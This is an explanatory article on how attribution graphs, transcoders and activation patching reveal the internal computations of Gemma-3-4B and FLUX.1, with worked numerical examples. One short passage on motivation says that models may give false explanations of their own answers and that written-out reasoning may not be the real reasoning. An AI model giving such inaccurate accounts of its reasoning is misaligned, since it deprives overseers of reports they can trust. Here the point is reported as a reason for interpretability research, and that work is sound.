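# Attribution graphs and causal probing in multimodal generative models

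## What are attribution graphs and causal probes, and which models are they used on?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the internal parts of a neural network combine to produce one output from one input. Some nodes represent pieces of the input, others represent patterns of activity inside the network, and the rest represent the output. Each arrow has a number that measures how much one node contributes to another. Causal probing means changing the activity inside a network while it runs and observing the effect on the output. Both techniques belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the computations inside neural networks produce their behaviour.

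Researchers first used attribution graphs on text-only models. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) developed the transcoder, the component used in most of these graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, gave the graphs their present form. Two groups then extended the method to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Gemma-3-4B, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applied it to FLUX.1, a diffusion transformer, which generates an image by removing noise in repeated passes through one network.

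### From a photograph to a word

Suppose someone gives Gemma-3-4B a photograph of a sea otter and asks which animal it shows. The model first resizes the photograph to 896 by 896 pixels. A separate network, the vision encoder, turns the photograph into vectors, which are lists of numbers that the language model can process. Gemma's encoder is a version of SigLIP, a network with about 417 million parameters that learned to match images with text. It divides the photograph into a 64 by 64 grid of patches, each 14 by 14 pixels, and computes one vector for each of the 4,096 patches.

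Processing so many vectors would take a lot of compute, so Gemma averages neighbouring ones into a 16 by 16 grid, as *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes. A linear map then converts each of the 256 remaining vectors into an image token with the 2,560 numbers that the language model uses. Each token corresponds to a square of 56 by 56 pixels, although the encoder has already mixed in information from the rest of the picture.

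Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) notes that the fixed resolution can make text unreadable and small objects disappear in large or elongated pictures. The model can counter this by cutting the picture into several crops and encoding each one. The figure of 256 image tokens is specific to Gemma 3, and its successor, Gemma 4, uses limits between 70 and 1,120, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

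A tokenizer splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a vocabulary of about 262,000 entries, each with its own learned vector. The language model handles image tokens like words, but they have no vocabulary entries, so there is no way to look up what image token number 140 means. This makes activity at image positions much harder to interpret than activity at text positions.

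Image tokens and text tokens now form one sequence, which passes through 34 layers. Each layer updates the vector x at every token position in two stages:

x′ = x + attention(x, vectors at other positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

Each layer adds to the vector instead of overwriting it. At any depth, the vector therefore equals the starting vector plus everything earlier layers have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Attribution graphs depend on it being a plain sum, because this lets researchers work out how much of it came from any particular layer.

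Attention is the stage that moves information between positions. The network computes three vectors at each position, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at others, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

attention = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the function that produces the weights. The weights settle where information comes from, and the values settle what arrives. In Gemma, image tokens exchange information with one another in both directions, while a text token receives information only from positions before it. If the photograph comes first, then, the word "animal" in the question can draw on the image tokens that cover the otter's whiskers, but no image token can draw on the question. The picture goes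 through the same processing whatever the user asks about it.

The second stage, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. In Gemma-3-4B it has 10,240 neurons per layer, or about 348,000 across all 34 layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. Because this function is nonlinear, two inputs that each have no effect alone may together activate a neuron, and there is no obvious rule for dividing the credit between them.

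After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every vocabulary entry. A high logit makes an entry likely to come next. The model might choose "sea" as the first word of its answer, append it to the sequence, and repeat the process to get "otter". The output at the end of an attribution graph of a vision-language model is usually one of these logits.

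### From a prompt to a picture

An image generator has no next word to predict. Diffusion models, as Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*, explain, learn to reverse a process that turns images into random noise. During training, the developers mix an image x with noise ε in varying proportions t:

z = (1 − t)x + tε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise. The network receives z and t and predicts the difference ε − x, which is the direction from the image to the noise. To generate a new image, a program starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict this direction, takes a small step the opposite way, and repeats.

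Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024 without a detailed technical description. Much of the public account of its architecture comes from *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025), which works it out from the source code, and from a shorter description by the developers in *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025). Two pretrained text encoders process a prompt such as "a white stop sign". T5 produces a vector for each token, and CLIP produces a single vector for the whole prompt. The image starts as noise in a compressed latent space, where each side is eight times shorter than in pixels. FLUX.1 groups this latent grid into two-by-two squares, so a 512 by 512 pixel image takes up 1,024 positions, and the text takes up another 512.

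Both sets of vectors enter the transformer. Its first 19 layers, or blocks, are "double-stream" blocks, which have separate weights and separate residual streams for text and image tokens. Esser and colleagues, who introduced the design, compare it to two independent transformers that meet only in the attention stage. There the model joins the two sequences, so that every text token can draw on every image token and vice versa, and then separates them again. The MLPs never mix the two. In the 38 "single-stream" blocks that follow, text and image tokens share the same weights. The model then discards the text tokens, and after the last pass a decoder turns the image tokens into pixels.

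Most older generators were U-Nets, networks built mainly from convolutions, in which the image drew on a fixed encoding of the prompt through one-way attention. In FLUX.1, the vectors for "white" and "stop sign" instead change from block to block and take in information from the emerging picture. *SHIFT* (2026) points out that the prompt also affects the image through the single CLIP vector, which helps set the normalization and the strength of each update throughout the network, separately from the word-by-word vectors.

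Each denoising step is one pass through all 57 blocks. Sampling from such a model typically takes 50 to 250 evaluations of the network, according to Batifol and colleagues. Developers can train faster versions, and Mazur and colleagues ran one of these, FLUX.1[schnell], with four steps. Every step uses the same weights, on a picture with less noise each time. This makes the tracing problem different from Gemma's. One pass produces a direction for each of 1,024 patches, with no single score for "the sign is red", and the network may work differently in the first step than in the last. Each graph that Mazur and colleagues draw explains one internal feature at one denoising step, rather than a whole image.

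### Neurons, features and transcoders

Neurons make poor units for a diagram of a network because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. An arrow from such a neuron to the word "otter" would explain very little.

One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition. A network with a few thousand dimensions per vector may have use for many more concepts than that. If each concept is rare, the network can store them as overlapping directions, since two concepts that seldom occur together seldom interfere. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this effect in small artificial networks, where polysemantic and cleanly interpretable neurons appeared in the same layer, as they do in real vision models.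 According to the paper, some of its other results, particularly those on the geometry of the directions, may not carry over to real networks. Ameisen and colleagues describe superposition as one suspected cause of polysemantic neurons.

If concepts lie along directions, a direction is a better unit to study. In this literature, a feature is a learned direction in a network's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a meaning people can name. Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature in the small language model GPT-2 that responds most strongly to word endings such as "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", so it apparently detects Polish surnames. FLUX.1 has a feature that is active on any red object in the picture.

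Two kinds of auxiliary network find such features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns to reconstruct an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. Those few features describe what is present at one point in the network. Researchers have trained SAEs on both the vision and language parts of models. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) trained them inside the vision encoders, which run before the language model, of two vision-language models, Gemma 3 and InternVL3.

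A transcoder is built in almost the same way as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP's output vector from its input vector, again through a few active features. Suppose there is an SAE feature for Polish surnames just before an MLP and another feature just after it. Between them are thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. An experiment on one sentence may show that the first feature activates the second, but not whether English surnames would also activate it or whether the Polish feature would have no effect in other sentences. A transcoder replaces the neurons with features whose connections researchers can read directly from the learned weights. These connections become the arrows of an attribution graph.

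Dunefsky and colleagues found no sign that transcoder features are harder to understand than SAE features. They inspected 50 random features of each kind from one layer of a language model, without knowing which kind they were looking at, and found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. The samples are too small for this difference to mean much. A more serious concern is that a transcoder only imitates an MLP. It makes errors, and even when its output is right, it may compute that output differently from the original MLP.

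The two image studies also each leave out part of the model. Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of the 34 layers of Gemma's language model but none for the vision encoder, so the image enters their graphs as 256 vectors that have already been computed. Mazur and colleagues trained theirs on the double-stream blocks of FLUX.1 and left out the 38 single-stream blocks because they lacked the computing power.

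### Readable, used, traced

Claims that a model "knows" or "uses" something combine three questions that need different evidence. A text-only example helps separate them. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, describe how the small language model Gemma-2-2B completes the sentence "The state containing Dallas has its capital in". To produce "Austin", the model might first identify the state as Texas, or it might associate Dallas directly with Austin.

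A linear probe tests whether "Texas" can be read from a model's activations. It is a simple classifier that learns to predict a label, here the name of the state, from the activations of one layer. If it succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the information is present in a form that a weighted sum can extract. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe how researchers used probes between 2016 and 2019 to build a rich catalogue of what language models contain, from parts of speech to sentence length, and they caution against concluding too much from the presence of information alone. A probe can succeed on information that no later layer uses. For example, a probe might recover from an image model's activations whether a photograph was taken indoors, even if that information has no effect on the model's answer to the user's question.

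To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change its internal activity. They can delete the activity that represents Texas (ablation), set it to a chosen strength (steering), or replace it with activity copied from a run on another sentence (activation patching). If they replace the Texas activity with California activity and the model now answers "Sacramento", the answer depends on the state. Causal probing is causal because the experimenter changes one thing inside the network and compares the outputs. A change in the output shows that the activity matters, but not which later steps it acted through.

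An attribution graph shows the intermediate steps in a model's computation. For the Dallas sentence, it shows features for Texas that feed features for saying "Austin". It also shows shortcut paths that run straight from Dallas to Austin, so both guesses about the model were partly right. A researcher who only deleted the model's representation of Texas, and saw the answer become less certain without changing, could easily have misread the result. But the graph describes a model in which transcoders replace the MLPs, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis about the mechanism and test it by intervening on the original model.

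The methods also differ in how much the researcher must know beforehand. A researcher has to think of Texas before probing for it or deleting it in an experiment. SAEs and attribution graphs list whatever features are active, including ones nobody expected. This is their main attraction in image models, where it is often hard to guess which visual properties a network represents. Researchers still have to work out what each feature means.

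### Why people want the answers

Yang and colleagues note that vision-language models are already used in medical imaging, driving and content moderation. The models' mistakes are hard to diagnose without examining their internals. One case the researchers examined is a hallucination about a six-fingered hand, which could have several causes. The vision encoder may have failed to capture the extra finger, or the information may have reached the language model but been outweighed by its strong prior that hands have five fingers. The wrong answer looks the same in both cases, but the first calls for a better encoder and the second for different training of the language model.

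Image generators make similar errors. When prompted for a white stop sign, a black ladybug or a blue pomegranate, FLUX.1 often makes the object red, because these objects are red in most of its training images. The word "white" may have affected the model but been outweighed, so the error does not prove that the model ignored it. Correcting such a bias without damaging the rest of the image requires knowing which signals compete and where in the model they interact. Mazur and colleagues point out that a control that removes an unwanted colour could also be used to insert or remove content against a user's wishes.

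Another reason to study a model's computation is to check the explanations it generates for its own answers. A vision-language model may generate the explanation that it recognized an otter by its whiskers when its answer depended on the kelp in the background. Behavioural experiments can expose some false explanations. According to Lindsey and colleagues, researchers used them to discover that the reasoning a language model writes out may not be the reasoning behind its answer. Such experiments are less suited to finding the true reason, or to distinguishing a model that plans ahead from one that only appears to. That would require comparing the stated reason with the computation itself, which depends on how well researchers can describe the computation.

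## How is an attribution graph computed?

Researchers train a set of transcoders once, then follow a series of steps to compute an attribution graph for each prompt. Dunefsky and colleagues introduced the central step, which traces a computation backwards from a late transcoder feature to the earlier features that activated it. Ameisen and colleagues kept this step and added transcoders that span several layers, nodes for the transcoders' errors, and a method for pruning the whole graph at once instead of path by path. The image studies use the same construction, with some changes for the image generator.

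### Training the transcoders

A transcoder for one layer computes two things:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the vector that enters the layer's MLP, and z is a long list of feature activations. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each activation is either zero (the feature is inactive) or positive. The value before ReLU is the feature's preactivation. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of W_enc), which determines which inputs activate it, and a decoder vector (a column of W_dec), which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. The b terms are constants.

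The list z is much longer than x, often by a factor of 32 or more, according to *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper describing an open-source program for computing these graphs. The extra length lets concepts that share neurons in the MLP have separate features in the transcoder. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer for the Qwen-3 family of language models.

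To train a transcoder, researchers run the original model on a large dataset, record what enters and leaves each MLP, and adjust the transcoder to minimize a loss. Dunefsky and colleagues used

loss = ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The squared term measures how far the transcoder's output is from the MLP's output. The other term penalizes the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A larger value of the constant λ leaves fewer active features to interpret but makes the imitation less accurate. For Gemma-3-4B, Yang and colleagues removed the penalty and kept only the 48 largest activations at each position in each layer. The original model's weights stay fixed throughout.

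### Matching the original model on one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP swapped for its transcoder. It can run by itself, but each transcoder makes small errors, which compound because later layers receive slightly wrong inputs. Even with the largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for an 18-layer research model, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

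They therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt and compute, for every layer and position, the part of the MLP's output that the transcoder missed:

error = MLP(x) − TC(x)

Adding this vector back as a constant makes each layer's output exactly right. The vector has no interpretation and becomes an error node in the graph. No arrows lead into error nodes, so a path traced backwards from the output stops when it reaches one.

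Two other nonlinear operations remain, the softmax that produces the attention weights and the normalization that divides a vector by a measure of its size before each attention or MLP stage. Researchers freeze both by recording the attention weights and the divisors from the original run and treating them as constants. The rest of the attention stage is linear: each attention head multiplies the vectors from other positions by a fixed matrix, known as the OV matrix, and each position receives a fixed weighted sum of the results. The graph can therefore show that information about a red planet moved from an image token to a word in the question, but not why the attention weights had the values that moved it there.

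The result is the local replacement model. On this one prompt, its activations and logits exactly match those of the original model. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it further away. Because the error terms correct for whatever the transcoders get wrong, the match is not evidence that the transcoders are good. Even a useless transcoder would produce an exact match, but nearly everything in the graph would come from error nodes.

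### What the arrows measure

The graph's nodes are the input token vectors, the active features, the error nodes and the output logits. A feature has a separate node at each position where it is active, so one that is active on three image tokens appears as three nodes. For the output, Hanna and Ameisen include the most likely next tokens until they cover 95 percent of the probability, up to ten tokens.

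After freezing, the only nonlinear operation left is the one that turns each feature's preactivation into its activation. If a source feature's activation doubles, its direct contribution to a later feature's preactivation doubles too. The weight of the arrow from source s to target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation. The virtual weight w(s→t) is the amount by which the target's preactivation would rise if the source's activation rose by one. With one transcoder per layer, it equals

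w(s→t) = dec(s)ᵀ J enc(t)

where dec(s) is the decoder vector of the source and enc(t) is the encoder vector of the target. J, the frozen Jacobian, is a matrix that describes how a change in the residual stream at the source's location carries over to the target's location when attention and normalization are frozen.

Ameisen and colleagues write J as a sum over every route between the two features that does not pass through another feature. At each layer, a route either continues in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the frozen attention weight and the OV matrix. A direct arrow may therefore pass through several attention heads and token positions.

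In the simplest case, both features are at the same token position, with no attention or normalization between them. J then leaves the vector unchanged, so the virtual weight is the dot product of the decoder and encoder vectors. For example, a decoder vector (0.4, 0.3, 0) and an encoder vector (0.8, −0.4, 0.5) give 0.32 − 0.12 + 0 = 0.2. If the source feature has activation 3, it adds 0.6 to the target.

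The activation changes with the prompt, but the dot product depends only on the transcoders' weights, so researchers can in principle read connections directly from the weights. In practice, Ameisen and colleagues ran into interference. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two features that are never active together can still have a large virtual weight. When they looked up the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games, many had no clear relation to games. Weighting each connection by how often the two features are active together removed many of the unrelated ones, but the ranking then depended heavily on those statistics. A graph for a single prompt avoids most of this problem because it contains only features that were active on that prompt.

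The arrows into a feature add up to its preactivation:

h(t) = Σ A(s→t), summed over all sources s

Any constant terms in the transcoder are added to this sum. The feature's activation is then ReLU(h(t)). A logit is computed the same way, but without the ReLU. Given the frozen attention and the error terms, these terms fully account for each active feature's activation.

Calculating each arrow separately would take too long, so researchers compute all the arrows into one target together. They place the target's encoder vector where the target receives its input and propagate it backwards through the frozen network, using the same procedure that computes gradients in training. When the target is a logit, Hanna and Ameisen instead use the output vector of that vocabulary entry minus the average output vector over all entries. The backward pass produces a vector at every earlier layer and position.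 The arrow's weight is the dot product of this vector with the source's decoder vector, multiplied by the source's activation. If the source is an input token or error node, its token vector or error vector replaces the activation and decoder vector.

Each target requires one backward pass. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues contrast this with earlier methods, which either deleted features one at a time and reran the model or used gradients to approximate the effects. Transcoder graphs give exact direct effects, but only under the frozen conditions.

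Images make the number of targets a problem. With 48 active features per position and layer, the 256 image tokens in Gemma-3-4B produce up to about 418,000 active features across its 34 layers, not counting those from the question. The usual solution is to start at the logits and repeatedly expand the features that seem to influence them most. Hanna and Ameisen stop after 7,500 features, which is enough for short sentences but would cover less than 2 percent of the features active on such an image. With this limit, their computation takes seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model and a minute or two for the 14-billion-parameter one.

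### A worked example

In an invented example, a vision-language model receives a photograph of Mars and is asked which planet it shows. Feature V is active on an image token that shows a red planet, feature T is active on the word "planet", and feature M represents Mars. V has activation 4 and T has activation 3. For simplicity, each feature is active at a single position, and the constant terms are zero.

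| Arrow | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| V → M | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| T → M | 3 × 0.2 | 0.6 |
| error → M | constant | 0.4 |
| M → "Mars" logit | 3 × 1.5 | 4.5 |
| V → "Mars" logit | 4 × 0.25 | 1.0 |
| error → "Mars" logit | constant | 0.5 |

The contributions to M add up to 3.0, which is its activation. The contributions to the logit add up to 6.0.

If V's activation is set to zero, M receives only 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0, and the logit falls by 4.0, to 1.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.0. The direct arrow from V to the logit accounts for 1.0 of that drop. The other 3.0 came through M, because V contributed 2.0 to M and M's weight on the logit is 1.5. Looking only at the arrows into the logit would therefore greatly underestimate how much the picture mattered.

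Experimenters often set a feature to a negative value because setting it to zero may have too little effect on the output. If V is −4, its contribution to M is −2.0, and M's preactivation is −2.0 + 0.6 + 0.4 = −1.0. M has a ReLU, so its activation is zero and the logit is 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 = −0.5. Extrapolating linearly from the graph's arrows would instead give 1.5 × (−1.0) + 0.25 × (−4) + 0.5 = −2.0. The arrows are exact for the activations on the original prompt, but a large enough change can switch a feature off, or switch on one that was inactive and had no node in the graph.

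Both calculations also keep the error contributions fixed at 0.4 and 0.5. In the original model, the computation that the transcoders missed might depend on the red planet too, in which case it would change when V does.

### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

The transcoders described so far each imitate the MLP of a single layer. Ameisen and colleagues instead use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features take their input at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is a sum over the features of all layers up to ℓ:

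ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over layers k = 1, …, ℓ

where a(k) contains the activations of the features at layer k. Each feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it contributes to. Its virtual weight on a later feature is the sum of dec(s, ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) enc(t) over the layers ℓ from the source's own layer up to the one before the target's.

Ameisen and colleagues train all layers together. Their loss adds up the squared errors across layers and includes the sparsity penalty

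λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dec(i)‖ · a(i)), summed over all features i

where ‖dec(i)‖ is the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together and c is a constant. Because tanh levels off at one, the penalty on a strongly active feature stops growing, whereas the penalty of Dunefsky and colleagues keeps rising with the activation. They also use a variant of ReLU, called JumpReLU, that keeps a feature at zero until its preactivation passes a threshold.

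The main benefit of cross-layer transcoders is shorter paths. In many language models, the residual stream grows in size from layer to layer. Normalization then shrinks the relative contribution of anything an early layer added, so the model has to amplify information repeatedly to preserve it. With one transcoder per layer, each round of amplification appears as another feature. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of only Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph replaces these with features in the first layer. The path from input to output averages 3.7 steps in the per-layer graph and 2.3 in the cross-layer graph.

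A missing feature is also less likely to break a short path. On a prompt about patent examiners being available by telephone, Ameisen and colleagues found that 61 percent of the influence from input to output passed only through features, rather than coming from an error node, with cross-layer transcoders, compared with 37 percent with per-layer ones. These figures come from one pair of graphs, but cross-layer transcoders also had a clear advantage on average over a larger set of prompts.

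However, the shorter graph may be wrong about the order of events. In the per-layer graph for the Copenhagen prompt, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two groups then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this reinforcement. If it also happens in the original model, the cross-layer transcoder reaches the right answer through different steps. A per-layer transcoder has to imitate each MLP at that MLP's own layer, so it preserves the sequence of layers better.

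Cross-layer transcoders also have more parameters. For the same number of features, the decoder parameters of per-layer transcoders are multiplied by about half the number of layers in the model, or 17 for a model with 34 layers. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with two million features for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 would take roughly 210 hours on an H100, a common AI processor. They argue that the extra computation is worthwhile because a cross-layer transcoder needs fewer features to perform as well. Because Yang and colleagues used per-layer transcoders, repeated features in their image graphs may be rounds of amplification instead of separate steps of reasoning about the picture.

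### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the output along all paths. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node so that they add up to one. If N is the matrix of these rescaled arrows, the strength of a path is the product of the values along it. Adding up paths of every length gives

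B = N + N² + N³ + … = (I − N)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. N contains the paths of one step, N² those of two steps, and so on. The entries of B that lead to the logits, weighted by the probability of each logit, are the nodes' influence scores.

In the Mars example, M supplies 4.5 of the logit's 6.0, so its influence is 0.75. V supplies one sixth of the logit directly and two thirds of M, so its influence is 0.17 + 0.75 × 0.67 = 0.67. The influence scores are 0.15 for T, 0.10 for the error into M, and 0.08 for the error into the logit. The scores add up to 1.75 rather than 1 because influence that passes from V through M counts toward both nodes' scores.

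Researchers then rank the nodes and keep the smallest set that reaches a chosen share of the total. With the common threshold of 0.8, only M and V remain in the example, since together they have 81 percent. Researchers select arrows similarly, scoring each one by multiplying its rescaled value by the influence of the node it leads to. The usual threshold for arrows is 0.98 of the remaining influence. The PyPI page for one version of *circuit-tracer* lists both thresholds as defaults. Mazur and colleagues use them for their image generator but never prune error nodes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), which traces circuits in language models, uses 0.8 for nodes and 0.95 for arrows.

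Ameisen and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand to balance keeping important paths against keeping the graph small enough to read. At thresholds of 0.8 and 0.98, pruning typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of arrows by a factor of 500. They also pruned the graph for one prompt, about an acronym for an invented organization, at several node thresholds. In the table below, completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that the graph still accounts for, counting error nodes and pruned nodes as unexplained.

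| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 removes about three quarters of the nodes and lowers completeness by 17 points. This is worthwhile for someone who has to interpret each node by hand, but it can remove nodes that matter. In the Mars example, pruning removes T, the feature for the word "planet". Deleting T from the model would lower M from 3.0 to 2.4 and the logit from 6.0 to 5.1. The pruned graph therefore makes the answer appear to come from the picture alone, even though the question contributed 15 percent of the logit. The remaining arrows into a node also no longer add up to its preactivation. M still has activation 3.0, but the only remaining feature with an arrow into it contributes 2.0.

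A hundred features that each add a little evidence for "Mars" may all fall below the threshold, although together they decide the answer. Because the scores use absolute values, a feature that adds 3 to M and another that subtracts 3 both rank as highly influential, even though they cancel out. A high score means that a node took part in the computation, but the signs of its arrows are needed to tell whether it helped or hindered the output.

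Yang and colleagues describe a simpler rule, which removes every arrow whose absolute weight is below a fixed cut-off. Because the rule depends only on the arrow's own weight, it would keep a strong arrow into a feature that barely affects the answer, whereas ranking by influence would probably remove it.

### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, many with similar roles. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different capitalizations and contexts. Only the word's initial D mattered for this prompt, and all three features had positive arrows to the same later nodes, so the researchers grouped them into one supernode.

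There is no fixed rule for making these groups. Researchers may combine features that are active in similar contexts, promote similar words, or have similar arrows, depending on what they want to explain. Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to promote one another and to affect later nodes in the same direction. To calculate the arrow between two supernodes, they add up the rescaled contributions from the source group to each feature in the target group. They then average these sums, giving more weight to features that receive more of their input from outside their own group.

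The finished diagram can be simple. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path leads from the words "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general, including basketball and football. Another leads from features for Michael Jordan to basketball features, which raise the logit for "basketball" and lower the logit for "football". The supernode for Michael Jordan also contains features for other celebrities and some polysemantic features, one of which is more active on the word "synergy" than on Jordan's name. The researchers included it because it played the same role as the others on this prompt.

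Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping by clustering features with similar decoder vectors or similar arrows, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another clustering technique to reduce the manual work. Yang and colleagues relied on human experts for their image graphs. Simplified diagrams also leave out features that are necessary but unsurprising, such as those recognizing a prompt as a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, so the completeness scores apply to the pruned graphs, not to the diagrams people usually see.

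## How do interventions show which parts of a model matter?

An attribution graph describes a modified copy of a model, so researchers intervene on the original to find out which of its parts matter. The most common technique is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. Some papers call it causal tracing or interchange intervention. It needs no transcoders, and it measures the full effect of the change, including shifts in attention that a graph leaves out.

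### Clean, corrupted and patched runs

Suppose a researcher has a photograph of a puppy lying on grass and another of a goat lying on grass, a pair that Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, use as an example. The question is always "Is this a puppy or a goat?" The procedure, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe for text, takes three runs:

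1. In the clean run, the model receives the puppy photograph, and a program saves its internal activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model receives the goat photograph, and the program records the scores of the two answers.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the goat photograph again, but the program overwrites one activation with the value saved from the puppy run. The later layers then compute as usual from the altered state.

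If the answer moves toward "puppy", the patched activation carries information that affects the answer. Repeating the third run with the patch at each layer and position maps where this information affects the answer.

The usual score is the logit difference, here the logit for "puppy" minus the logit for "goat". If it is 3 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, then

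total effect = clean − corrupted = 3 − (−1) = 4

indirect effect = patched − corrupted = 2 − (−1) = 3

share restored = 3 / 4 = 75%

The total effect is how much changing the photograph changes the answer. The indirect effect is how much of that change patching a single component can undo. These shares of the total effect may add up to far more than 100 percent because, as with influence scores in a graph, the same signal is counted again for each component on its path. A share of 75 percent therefore does not mean that the component contributes three quarters of the total effect.

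The result also depends on how the output is measured. If "puppy" and "goat" were the only possible answers, the probability of "puppy" in the three runs would be 95, 27 and 88 percent, and the same patch would restore 90 percent of the lost probability. Measuring probability can also hide the effect of components that work against the correct answer. Zhang and Nanda found an attention head in the language model GPT-2 that lowers the correct answer's score. The correct answer had a probability of only 3 percent in the corrupted run, so the head could hardly lower it further. Its effect was visible in the logit difference but not in the probability. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) instead counts how often a patch changes the model's top answer. This is easy to interpret but ignores any effect too small to change the answer.

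Researchers can patch the residual stream, the output of an attention or MLP stage, a single attention head or a single feature. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend starting with large components. A patch to the residual stream after layer 20 includes everything the first 20 layers computed at that position, so a large effect does not mean layer 20 did the computing. Path patching is more precise because it lets the change reach only one chosen later component. It is the closest counterpart to an arrow in an attribution graph.

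Some researchers patch several neighbouring layers at once when patching a single layer has little effect. In the largest version of GPT-2, Zhang and Nanda patched windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLP layers. The peak effects were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. A peak therefore reflects the combined effect of the whole window, and the layer at its centre may contribute little by itself.

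### Restoring an answer and breaking it

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting an activation from the goat run into the puppy run and checking whether the model stops answering "puppy". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and they call restoring clean activations denoising. Noising tests whether an activation is necessary to keep the answer, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to bring the answer back.

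The two tests can give different results. Suppose a model answers "puppy" whenever it detects either floppy ears or a puppy's muzzle. Restoring either signal in the goat run brings the answer back, so both seem important. But replacing only one signal in the puppy run has no effect, because the other is still there. A researcher who ran only the second test would conclude that neither signal matters. If the model instead needs both signals, replacing either one changes the answer, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

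Researchers have found such backups in language models, where some attention heads do little until another head fails and then take over its task. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. At that rate, removing a component that normally adds 1.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3, which would understate the component's contribution.

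Vision-language models also seem to carry the same information in several places. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, restored groups of components in five models, first one component at a time and then all together. The joint effect averaged only 32 percent of the sum of the individual effects, ranging from 7 to 69 percent. They attribute the gap to redundancy, but they summed absolute values, so components that push the answer in opposite directions also lower the percentage. The gap may therefore overstate the redundancy.

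*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticizes papers that patch a set of components, see the behaviour change and call the set "the mechanism". A successful patch identifies one way to control the output, and other components might control it equally well. The paper recommends patching in both directions as a practical step toward stronger claims. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* does this, and so does *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (2026), which studies how vision-language models judge whether an input is safe. The latter also mixes the two activations:

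a′ = (1 − ε) a(original run) + ε a(other run)

where ε is 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Intermediate strengths can show whether the verdict shifts gradually or flips at some threshold.
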